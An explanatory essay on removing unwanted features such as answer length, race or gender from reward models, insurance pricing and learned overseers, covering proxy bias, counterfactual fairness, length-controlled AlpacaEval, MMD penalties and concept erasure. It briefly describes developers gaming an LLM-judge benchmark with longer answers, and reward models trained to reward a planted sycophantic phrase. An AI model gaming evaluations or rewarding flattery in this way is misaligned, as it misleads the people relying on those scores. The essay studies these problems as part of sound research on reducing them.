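Reward models usually learn from comparisons rather than scores, so the averaging applies to the probability of winning. Suppose a long answer has a 2-point lead over an equally good short one in the Bradley–Terry formula, and so wins 88% of the time. When an answer with bullet points is compared with an equally good one without them, only the first is long in 81% of pairs, the two have the same length in 18%, and only the second is long in 1%. On average, the answer with bullet points wins about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.42 points. This is slightly less than the 1.6 points from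 averaging scores directly, but the bias is in the same direction.

### The linear version

Statisticians have long known a version of this result as omitted-variable bias. A teaching note, *omitted variable bias* (2015), introduces it with a society in which prejudice affects pay. Hourly wages $y$ depend on years of education $x$ and on race $s$, which is 1 for black workers and 0 for white workers:

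$$y = b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 s + e$$

A data scientist who thinks that wages should not depend on race leaves $s$ out and fits a model with education alone. But education is correlated with race, so it partly predicts the missing variable. The best linear guess of $s$ from $x$ has the slope $d = \mathrm{Cov}(x,s)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Putting this guess in place of $s$ gives the new coefficient on education:

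$$b_1^\star = b_1 + b_2\, d$$

When race is removed from the model, the coefficient on education changes by the effect of race multiplied by the association between education and race. Suppose prejudice lowers black workers' pay by 5 dollars an hour, and each extra year of education goes with a 4-percentage-point fall in the probability that a worker is black. The model will overstate the value of a year of education by $(-5) \times (-0.04) = 0.20$ dollars an hour. If an employer uses the model to set pay, people with little education will lose out whatever their race, and black workers will be overrepresented among them.

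With several proxies, each proxy's relevant association with $A$ is its coefficient in a regression that predicts $A$ from all the remaining inputs. In the long-answer example, this coefficient is 0.8 when bullet points are the only marker and 0.49 for each marker when there are two. Multiplying these coefficients by the 2-point bonus gives the weights of 1.6 and 0.98 again.

### Many weak proxies

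*Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that reads CVs and proposes starting salaries at a company that has underpaid women in the past. Deleting the gender field still leaves clues to gender, such as hobbies that are more popular with one sex and, in some languages, the endings of nouns and adjectives. Where only men do compulsory military service, the age at which someone entered university is another clue. Hobbies and university age are unreliable evidence on their own, but a model can combine them.

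Weak evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose a marker appears in 55% of long answers and 45% of short ones. Its correlation with length is only 0.1, and guessing length from it would be right 55% of the time. If this were the only proxy, 1% of the labellers' bonus would remain after length was hidden. With 100 such markers, all independent among answers of the same length, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time, and more than half of the bonus would remain. With 400 markers, the vote would be right about 98% of the time. A designer who deleted every input whose correlation with length exceeded 0.2 would keep all of these markers.

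The independence matters a great deal. If all 100 markers reflected a single writing habit, they would be little better than one.

Inputs can together reveal a feature even when none of them individually correlates with it. Suppose every long answer has either both a heading and a summary or neither, while every short answer has exactly one of the two. If headings were equally common in long and short answers, and summaries were too, neither would correlate with length. But anyone who checked for both would know whether an answer was long or short.

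A designer should therefore test all the remaining inputs together, by training a classifier to predict the withheld feature from them. Ceccon and colleagues did this for several datasets besides their chest X-rays. As with the X-rays, they withheld a protected attribute and changed every favourable training label in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable. They tested the models on data with the original labels and measured the gap between the two groups in how often the models correctly identified favourable cases.

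| Prediction and withheld attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap with original labels | Gap with biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Local crime rate, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Credit risk, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
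| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The biased labels widened the gap most where the other inputs predicted the attribute well, and hardly at all in the last two rows. In those rows, the labels made the models worse at recognising favourable cases in both groups. The weighted average predicts this, because a model that can't tell the groups apart spreads the penalty over everyone.

The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies one at a time from the income and employment data. As the protected attribute became harder to predict, the biased labels had less effect on the gap. This is better evidence that the proxies were responsible, although removing them also took away other information the models could use.

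### When withholding succeeds in theory

The derivation also shows that hiding a feature works if the remaining inputs carry no information about $A$. The weights in the average are then the same for every input, so the overseer cannot favour one value of $A$ over another. Random assignment can ensure this. For example, labellers may tend to prefer whichever answer appears on the left of the screen. If the software assigns the sides at random, a reward model that receives only the text of the answers cannot learn to reward that position, because the text carries no information about it. There is rarely such a guarantee for features of people or their writing.

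Withholding $A$ also works if the labels do not depend on it once $X$ is known. Then $\mu(x,a)$ is the same for every value of $a$, so the weights make no difference. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that under this condition the blind price equals a price designed to remove proxy discrimination.

In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) construct an extreme case in which an insurer knows two things about each customer, $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute, but a customer's expected claims depend only on $X_1$. The best price is $X_1$ whether or not the insurer knows the attribute, so no information about the attribute enters the price through $X_2$, even though $X_2$ is a strong proxy for it.

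In this example $X_1$ also has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute, so the groups still pay slightly different prices on average. Lindholm and colleagues do not consider this discriminatory. They point out that a rule against any such difference would forbid one insurer to use $X_1$ but allow a competitor to use it if that competitor's customers showed no such correlation. This argument would not satisfy someone who cares most about equal average prices.

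For a trained overseer, this means that correcting the labels can work as well as removing the proxies. If the labellers had not given a bonus for length, the overseer would give bullet points zero weight, however well they predicted length. But the designer needs to know the lengths of at least a sample of answers to check for such a bonus.

An overseer may also be unable to combine the clues. In the example of headings and summaries, a linear model that gives each marker a separate weight could not recover length, while a neural network could. This protection may disappear when the designer replaces the overseer with a more capable one, even if the inputs stay the same.

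Finally, the argument does not apply to an overseer whose scoring rule was not learned from biased labels. A checklist gives weight to bullet points only if its author makes them a criterion. The author might still choose a proxy on purpose, as redlining lenders did. An LLM judge is harder to classify, because it may have learned similar associations in earlier training. The formula can't predict how large those associations are or which groups they favour.

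Since these conditions can hold to different degrees, the results of hiding an attribute should vary, and they do. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested the removal of a protected attribute in four policy settings. Removing the attribute somewhat reduced disparities in models for school crowdfunding and student outcomes, but made the student model moderately less precise. It had no effect in a model for housing safety. In a model for the mental health of inmates, removing race made disparities slightly worse on average.

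### What a recoverable feature does not prove

Tschantz explains in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) that the word "proxy" can refer to either recoverability or reliance. Calling zip code a proxy for race in lending may mean only that the two are correlated, whereas saying that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race is a claim about the model and needs different evidence. Correlations are so common that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many features.

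Tschantz also asks whether a model uses a proxy because the attribute is unavailable. In the example of long answers it clearly does, since the weight on bullet points is zero when length is visible and 1.6 when length is hidden. A designer who has data on the withheld feature can test for this by training the overseer once with the feature and once without it. If the weight on bullet points stays the same, labellers may just find answers with bullet points easier to read. But the comparison can miss some cases. Tschantz notes that certain training methods, such as ridge regression, use every input that correlates with the label, so a model may use a proxy even when it also has the attribute.

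A designer who only prompts an LLM judge cannot retrain it for this comparison, so they have to measure how its scores change when the proxies change.

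## The case for seeing the feature and cancelling its effect

Hiding a feature can lead an overseer to rely on proxies for it, so some researchers would show the overseer the feature, at least during training, and then cancel its effect on the score. To do that, they have to work out what the score would have been without the effect, and the best-known method relies on a causal model.

### Counterfactual fairness

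Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. If a female candidate had been a man, he might also have played other sports, taken fewer career breaks and received a reference letter with different adjectives. The definition compares her actual score with the score after all of these changes, so swapping "she" for "he" in her letter does not test it.

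A causal graph records which changes follow from which. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. The descendants of a variable are all the nodes one can reach from it by following the arrows. Kusner and colleagues give each node an equation that computes it from its direct causes and from background variables $U$, the unobserved traits and accidents that nothing else in the model causes. Working out a counterfactual score then takes three steps. One infers the person's $U$ from what is known about them, sets $A$ to a different value, and recomputes everything downstream of $A$ while holding $U$ fixed. The score $\hat Y$ is counterfactually fair if, for every $x$, $a$, $a'$ and $y$,

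$$P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)=P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)$$

The subscript $A\leftarrow a'$ means we set $A$ to $a'$ and recompute the score. Both sides start from the same person's actual data, so the formula compares one person in two situations rather than two similar people.

Any score that depends only on non-descendants of $A$ satisfies the definition, because changing $A$ changes none of its inputs. But Kusner and colleagues concede that in many problems race or gender influences nearly all observed features, if not all. When it influences all of them, they base the score on estimates of the background traits.

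Critics doubt that the counterfactual has a definite meaning. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) points out that one must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual world. For example, one must decide whether a candidate of another race would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Kusner and colleagues treat "race" as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, some of which researchers can make, such as putting a different name on a job application. That is a reasonable defence of such experiments, but changing the name measures only the effect of perceived race, not how a different childhood would have altered the rest of the application.

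### The red car

Kusner and colleagues' main example is an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a customer's car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to choose red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to choose red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents.

To put numbers on this, let $A$ be 1 for members of the group, who make up half of the customers, and 0 for everyone else. Let $U$ be aggressiveness, which is independent of $A$ and has a variance of 1. Let $X$ measure a customer's taste for red cars and $Y$ the accident risk:

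$$X = A + U, \qquad Y = U$$

The variance of $A$ is 0.25. If the insurer hides race, the best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X$ has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{1}{0.25+1} = 0.8$$

Membership of the group raises $X$ by 1, which raises the predicted risk by 0.8, although it has no effect on the real risk. If the insurer also uses race, the best prediction is $X - A$, which is exactly $U$. This removes both the unfair shift and the prediction error, whereas the blind prediction has a mean squared error of 0.2.

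Unlike the labels behind the bonus for long answers, these labels are accurate, and race has no influence on them. But race does distort the evidence, and an insurer can correct for the distortion only if it knows the customer's race, so hiding race creates the unfairness.

With the corrected prediction, however, the insurer charges two customers with the same car different prices if they differ in race. Suppose both have $X = 1$, but one belongs to the group and has an aggressiveness of 0, while the other is outside it and has an aggressiveness of 1. The insurer charges the second customer more, and the only recorded difference between them is race. Someone who objects to every use of race will object to this too. The insurer can't meet that objection and also be counterfactually fair unless it gives everyone the same score, because Kusner and colleagues prove that in a linear model of this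 kind, any other prediction from $X$ alone is counterfactually unfair.

Adding $A$ to the inputs is enough only because race doesn't influence $Y$. Kusner and colleagues also describe a city that predicts arrests from people's neighbourhoods. Segregation has affected where people of each race live, and the police make more arrests where they patrol more, so race influences the arrest records through the neighbourhood. In another example, a university predicts its graduates' success, which depends partly on gender because of discrimination. An accurate model that sees $A$ will reproduce these influences, so the designer has to base the score on the background traits instead.

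Kusner and colleagues tried this on survey data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from an entrance exam and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex influenced all three measures, so they could not use any observed feature directly. One of their fair models inferred a hidden variable they called knowledge. The other used only the part of each student's exam score and earlier grades that race and sex did not predict.

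| Inputs to the prediction | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Exam, earlier grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Exam and earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Parts of the exam and grades not predicted by race and sex | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Fairness reduced accuracy modestly. When the researchers simulated a change of race, both ordinary models' predictions shifted, but those of the model without race and sex shifted less. Hiding the attributes therefore helped somewhat here, unlike in the red car example. The simulation assumed that the researchers' causal model was true, so it could not test that model.

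No data can fully test this causal model. Suppose that aggressiveness is distributed symmetrically around zero, and that moving a driver into the other group would reverse his temperament, so that every aggressive member would have been a cautious non-member. The insurer's records would be the same, and $X - A$ would still predict accidents perfectly. But $X - A$ would now change if the driver's group changed, so it would be counterfactually unfair. Even an experiment that assigned drivers to groups at random could not tell the two models apart, because nobody observes the same driver in both groups. This alternative is far-fetched, but Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and they advise treating any such model as provisional.

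### When accuracy requires an unfair score

The blind insurer had no wish to discriminate. It responded to race because that was the most accurate way to predict accidents from the car. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a general account of when this happens. They add nodes to a causal graph for a decision and for the objective that the decision-maker maximises. For an overseer, the decision is the score, and the objective is how closely the score matches the labels. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal decision rule responds to it, meaning that some change in the variable would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal rules are counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. When it does, more data or longer training can't solve the problem, because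 the most accurate score is itself unfair.

Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and education determines the grades. Gender influences none of these. The predictor therefore has an incentive to respond to race but not to gender, even though gender is the only one of the two it receives as an input. An auditor who read only the list of inputs would worry about gender and miss race.

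The way to find such incentives is to delete from the graph every input that is useless once the others are known, then check whether a path of arrows still leads from the attribute to the decision. In the example, the path from race runs through the high school, so Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the school. They add that this makes race more useful to the predictor. Adding a student's race as an input would not improve predictions that already use the school, but it would improve predictions made without it. Any other input that correlates with race could then bring the problem back.

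The test uses only the graph's arrows, so it can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. For the insurer that sees both race and car, the graph contains a path from race to the prediction, but race has no net effect on the optimal prediction because its two effects cancel exactly.

The university might also want to keep the high school as a predictor. If some schools teach more than others, the school predicts grades for a reason that many people would accept. Kusner and colleagues raise the same issue with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women applied to more competitive courses and so were rejected more often. They regard the choice of course as the applicant's own and accept its effect on admission. For such cases they offer a weaker definition, in which the designer lists the unfair paths from $A$ to the outcome and holds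 the variables on other paths at their actual values. People can still disagree about which paths belong on the list. Someone who believes that earlier discouragement shaped women's choices would count the path through the course as unfair.

### Averaging the feature out

A simpler method requires no causal graph. The designer trains the overseer with $A$ among its inputs, then scores each new case under every possible value of $A$ and averages the results with fixed weights $w_a$:

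$$s(x) = \sum_a w_a\,\mu(x,a)$$

Marginalisation averages $\mu(x,a)$ over the values of the feature $a$, using fixed weights. The best blind predictor averages the same $\mu(x,a)$, but its weights shift with every proxy in $x$. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind, with fixed weights, for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for something.

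In the example of long answers, a reward model that has length as an input gives long answers the full 2 points that labellers gave them. If the designer then averages the model's scores for "long" and "short" with equal weight, every answer receives 1 point and long answers lose their advantage. When length was hidden, long answers kept an advantage of 1.28 points with one marker and 1.56 with two.

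Pope and Sydnor recommend their method over banning contentious variables, such as zip codes and credit scores, because it removes their effect as proxies but keeps the accuracy that a ban would lose. A zip code keeps whatever weight it has among people of the same race. Two people with the same $x$ always get the same score, as they would after redaction. Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, calls such a rule "mistaken identity", because it makes the decision-maker act as if everyone had the same, possibly blended, identity. In every unfair equilibrium of Zhu's economic model, the rule benefits the group that suffers discrimination.

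Marginalisation does not make a score counterfactually fair, and in the red car example it makes the score less fair than the blind model's. The model that sees race predicts $X - A$, where subtracting $A$ makes the prediction fair. Averaging over $A$ replaces that correction with a constant, giving $X - 0.5$, so membership of the group now raises the predicted risk by a full point, compared with 0.8 for the blind model. The table shows how much the score changes when $A$ goes from 0 to 1, for three sources of labels, with $X = A + U$ throughout.

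| Source of the labels | Predict from $X$ | Predict from $X$ and $A$ | Average over $A$ | Predict from $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ has no influence: $Y = U$ | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $A$ acts through $X$: $Y = U + 0.5X$ | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Labellers add a bonus: $Y = U + 2A$ | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging removes the labellers' bonus but keeps the whole effect of $A$ on $X$. That is right if $X$ is a legitimate qualification, but not if it is a distorted measurement. Predicting from $U$ removes both the bonus and the effect of $A$ on $X$, but the designer has to know that $X = A + U$.

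Averaging can also be used with a prompted LLM judge. Chae and colleagues' judges gave higher scores to selections that the prompt described as their own. A designer could score every selection twice, once described as the judge's own and once as another's, and average the two scores. This would cancel the effect of the description, whoever made the selection. It would not cancel a judge's bias toward features of its own work, because nobody fitted the judge to data that included the true author as an input.

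### Length-controlled scores for chatbots

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, applies a similar correction for answer length, a feature that nobody can delete. An LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline model's, and developers could raise a chatbot's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that adjusts for this. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the chatbot and the difference in length between the two answers (*RainbowPO*, 2024). It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted preferences. In terms of marginalisation, this puts all the weight on a single value of the feature, "the same length as the baseline".

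Suppose that a chatbot beats the baseline 73% of the time, which is a lead of 1 point in log-odds, and that the regression attributes 0.6 of this point to longer answers. Removing the length term leaves 0.4, or a win rate of about 60%. (This treats all the questions as alike.)

The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chat Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. It also made the benchmark much harder to game with long answers.

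The regression can separate length from quality only if each chatbot writes some long answers and some short ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check this. If a chatbot's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, its score at equal length is an extrapolation. One remedy would be to prompt that chatbot for longer or shorter answers and add them to the data. Any overseer trained with $A$ visible has the same problem when the other inputs almost determine $A$, because the data then contain few cases that could separate the effect of $A$ from the effects of those inputs.

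*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the corrected scores with human judgements. It measured how often each of three types of GPT-4 answer beat the baseline: concise answers, detailed answers and answers meant to be of higher quality.

| Type of answer | Human win rate | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
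| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The correction moved the judge further from the human verdicts in all three cases. This is probably because longer answers often contain more information, which people value, and the regression removes that benefit along with the reward for padding. But the human win rates are an imperfect standard. People compared answers of different lengths, while the corrected score estimates the result at equal length, and people may be biased towards long answers themselves. The same work proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which brought the judge's win rates within about 1.1 points of the human ones for every type.

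### Counterfactual invariance

A reward model reads text, and nobody can write down the equations that produce an essay. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a goal that doesn't require them. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to a feature $A$ if

$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

where $X(a)$ is the text as it would have been had $A$ taken the value $a$, with all else left fixed. Testers often approximate this by editing, for instance by changing "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review and checking whether a model still considers the review positive.

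Editing works for single words, but changing the mood or length of a whole document is much harder. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived statistical patterns that an invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on how the label and the text were produced. If people read a text and then label it, and some outside cause makes the label correlate with $A$, an invariant model's scores must have the same distribution for every value of $A$. In other cases the label comes first, as when a reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. The scores then need to have the same distribution across values of $A$ only among texts with the same label.

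Veitch and colleagues encourage invariance by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions. They apply it either to all the scores at once (marginal) or separately within each label (conditional).

In one experiment they trained BERT, an early language model, to predict ratings from clothing reviews. They flipped a coin for each review and altered the words "the" and "a" according to the result, writing "thexxxxx" for "the" in half of the reviews. They also chose the training reviews so that the coin predicted the rating. They then switched the altered words in test reviews to measure how much the model relied on them. The conditional penalty, which suits data where the label comes first, cut the share of changed predictions to 1.4% with little loss of accuracy. The marginal penalty cut it to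 2.8% at best, and strong marginal penalties damaged accuracy. When the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, a model trained with the wrong penalty was more sensitive to the swaps than one trained with no penalty.

A designer therefore still needs to know something about the causal structure, though much less than Kusner and colleagues require. Passing the statistical test also doesn't prove invariance, because the test compares groups of texts and invariance must hold for each text.

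### Is it just equal outcomes?

When $A$ is race or sex, fairness researchers call equal distributions of scores across groups demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues show that, in the causal structures they study, counterfactual fairness implies either demographic parity or equalized odds, which requires equal distributions only among people with the same outcome. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity. If they are right, a designer can ignore the causal graph and compare the groups' scores. Silva, who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, replied with *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

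Kusner and colleagues had already proved a limited version of the link. A counterfactually fair score also satisfies demographic parity if it uses only background traits that are independent of $A$ and can be calculated exactly from $A$ and $X$. The prediction $X - A$ for the red car is an example.

The link can fail if the traits are not independent of $A$ in the data. Suppose the insurer's advertising attracts unusually aggressive drivers from one group. Predictions based only on aggressiveness will then be higher on average for that group, even though no driver's prediction depends on race.

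Inferring from equal group results that the individual criterion holds is even less safe. Suppose an overseer favours group members born on even dates and non-members born on odd dates. Both groups get the same distribution of scores, yet changing anyone's group would reverse their result. Kusner and colleagues warn about this kind of case, in which strong discrimination in both directions averages out. Comparing groups is a useful check, but it cannot replace the individual criterion.

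### Penalties for reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply Veitch and colleagues' penalty to reward models. They sort the training answers into bins by the unwanted feature, such as length, and penalise differences between the bins' distributions of scores:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

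The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The designer has to measure the feature in the training data, but the finished reward model doesn't need the feature as a separate input to score answers.

To test the method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They trained a reward model on these pairs, used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers to 92.67% of the questions. The marginal penalty lowered this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty to 19.78%. Veitch and colleagues' theory would favour the conditional penalty, because the researchers had added the phrase according to which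 answer was preferred. The user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the experiment measures reliance on a stock phrase and doesn't test whether the model would endorse a false belief.

On a test of discrimination by race, gender and age, where lower scores are better, the average score was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal penalty. But when the prompts only hinted at gender, the conditional penalty increased the gender effect from 0.181 to 0.264. In a test on film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant topics but made its classifications less accurate, while the marginal penalty made them more accurate.

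The penalty has the same weakness as length control. If long answers in the training data really are better on average, forcing every bin to have the same distribution of scores will penalise some of that quality.

Hiding $A$ from the reward model can also introduce arbitrary differences, because the model must cancel the effect of $A$ using other inputs. Suppose an insurer may not use race when it sets prices, but knows each customer's taste in music, $W$, which equals $A$ plus some unrelated variation. It can equalise the two groups by giving $W$ a negative weight to offset the positive weight on $X$. This cancels the effect of $A$ but leaves the unrelated variation in $W$, so two members of the same group with the same car and driving style will pay different prices if they like different music.

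### Training on rewritten answers

Developers can also show a reward model pairs of answers that differ in a known way, but such pairs are hard to make for a feature like length. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words while leaving everything else unchanged. A shorter answer has to leave something out or say it differently, so changing only the length is not well defined.

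*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) avoids this difficulty by varying the features that should count. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

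A second set of examples teaches the reward model to ignore other differences between answers, without the designer having to name them. Crome attaches a pair of answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If two answers about photosynthesis appear under a question about tax law, neither helps, so a reward model that prefers the longer or better formatted one is relying on irrelevant features. The training loss pushes the model's predicted probability that either answer is preferred towards one half.

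Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. Using Gemma-2-9B as the base model and comparing answers in pairs, Crome scored 87.84%. An ordinary reward model scored 81.22%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, scored 82.54%. Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. With Bradley–Terry training, Crome led RRM by only 2 points overall and did worse on difficult chat questions.

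RewardBench measures general accuracy, while reWordBench tests invariance more directly by altering the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than competing methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, and by up to 9.1 points overall. Versions of Crome with ties also did better than one without them, so the improvement did not come only from the extra examples of good and bad answers.

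Srivastava and colleagues admit that their rewrites only approximate ideal counterfactual texts, which are unattainable. A rewrite that corrects an error may also make an answer longer. To offset this, they attach the same pair of answers to an unrelated question and label it a tie, so the difference in length remains but no longer comes with a difference in quality.

### Splitting the representation

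Other methods divide a model's internal representation of an answer into a part that should affect the score and a part that should not. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) train an encoder to produce two sets of variables from which a decoder can reconstruct the text. A penalty discourages the first set from depending on the unwanted feature, and the reward model receives only that set. Ng and colleagues prove that such a split can recover all the information unrelated to the feature under certain assumptions, including that changes in the feature have varied enough effects on the variables that depend on it.

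They planted the same agreeing phrase as Wang and colleagues, but included prompts in which the user's suggestion was wrong. They varied how often the phrase appeared with the correct answer in the test data. The method's worst accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. On shoe reviews in which the topic misleadingly predicted the verdict, the figures were 0.60, 0.34 and 0.31. Guessing gives about 0.5, so the method avoided the worst failures without becoming very accurate. All these reward models were built on BERT, which is very small by current standards.

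Ng and colleagues also prove that if several labellers each respond to a different mixture of features, the features they all share are identifiable. Designers who cannot measure the unwanted feature can then treat these shared features as the legitimate ones. The proof assumes that no unwanted feature influences every labeller. If every labeller likes long answers, for example, length will be treated as legitimate.

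*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a measured feature nor a comparison of labellers. An encoder splits the original representation into two parts. The reward model computes its score from one part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A separate component learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. A decoder must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so the encoder cannot simply discard information.

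To test their reward model, they added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and spread it evenly among the test answers. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and theirs by 1.7 points. On mathematics problems, their model's average score barely varied with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups.

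These are strong results, but the method's design does not fully explain them. During training, the planted phrase predicted which answer people preferred, just as real quality did. Training therefore encouraged the encoder to keep the phrase in the part that determines the score and remove it from the other part. The limit on information may have helped exclude the phrase from the part that determines the score, but it applies to every feature and cannot single out the unwanted ones.

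## Erasing the feature inside the model, or admitting only approved criteria

A designer can also edit a trained model's representation instead of training a new one. A language model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces an output. Concept erasure changes the activations so that a chosen feature can no longer be read from them. If this works, the later layers cannot use a candidate's gender, whether the clue was a pronoun or a women's rowing team, whereas redaction removes only the clues that somebody thought of.

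### Equal averages

The best-understood methods guard against linear classifiers, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Let $X$ be the list of activations for a text and $A$ the withheld feature. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can predict $A$ better than a constant guess if and only if the average of $X$ is the same for every value of $A$:

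$$E[X \mid A=a] = E[X] \quad \text{for all } a$$

The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average point. The usual training losses are convex, so a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. A linear classifier therefore can't get a lower loss than it would if every text were replaced with its group's average. If the groups have the same average, the replaced texts are all identical, and the classifier can't use them to tell the groups apart.

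LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the group averages equal. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions in which the group averages differ, and then undoes the rescaling. For a feature with two values, this removes one direction out of hundreds or thousands. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other edit of this type changes the activations less, measured by mean squared distance.

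The theorem also applies to the scores of many reward models, which are a linear function of the last layer's activations. If the designer erases length from that layer, long and short answers will get the same average score, at least on the data used to fit the edit. Like the penalties on reward models, this also removes any advantage that long answers deserve.

In one test, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations that BERT produces for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a model that predicts each person's profession from the activations fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession, the typical gap between how often the model classified men and women correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession model on the edited activations, its accuracy rose to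 78.1% and the gap widened again to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because the erasure equalises the average activations of men and women across all the biographies, whereas the gap compares men and women in the same profession.

A language model has many layers, and a later layer can reconstruct a feature from what an earlier edit left behind. Belrose and colleagues therefore also tried erasing a feature at every layer in turn. When they erased parts of speech from LLaMA-7B, the model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions had no such effect. Linear erasure can evidently remove information that a nonlinear network uses, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

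### What a nonlinear reader can recover

Suppose one activation is 0 for every woman, 1 for half of the men, and −1 for the other half. Its average is 0 in both groups, so it is useless to a linear classifier. But squaring it reveals everyone's gender. A neural network can easily learn to do something similar, and the remaining layers of a language model are a neural network.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information survives erasure. The researchers took embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an input) of celebrity photographs from four image models and used LEACE to erase attributes of the people shown. On the photographs used to fit the edit, linear classifiers had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, they reached 0.54 to 0.55 on average, so an auditor who tried only linear classifiers would have thought the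 attributes were almost gone. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90 on the new photographs.

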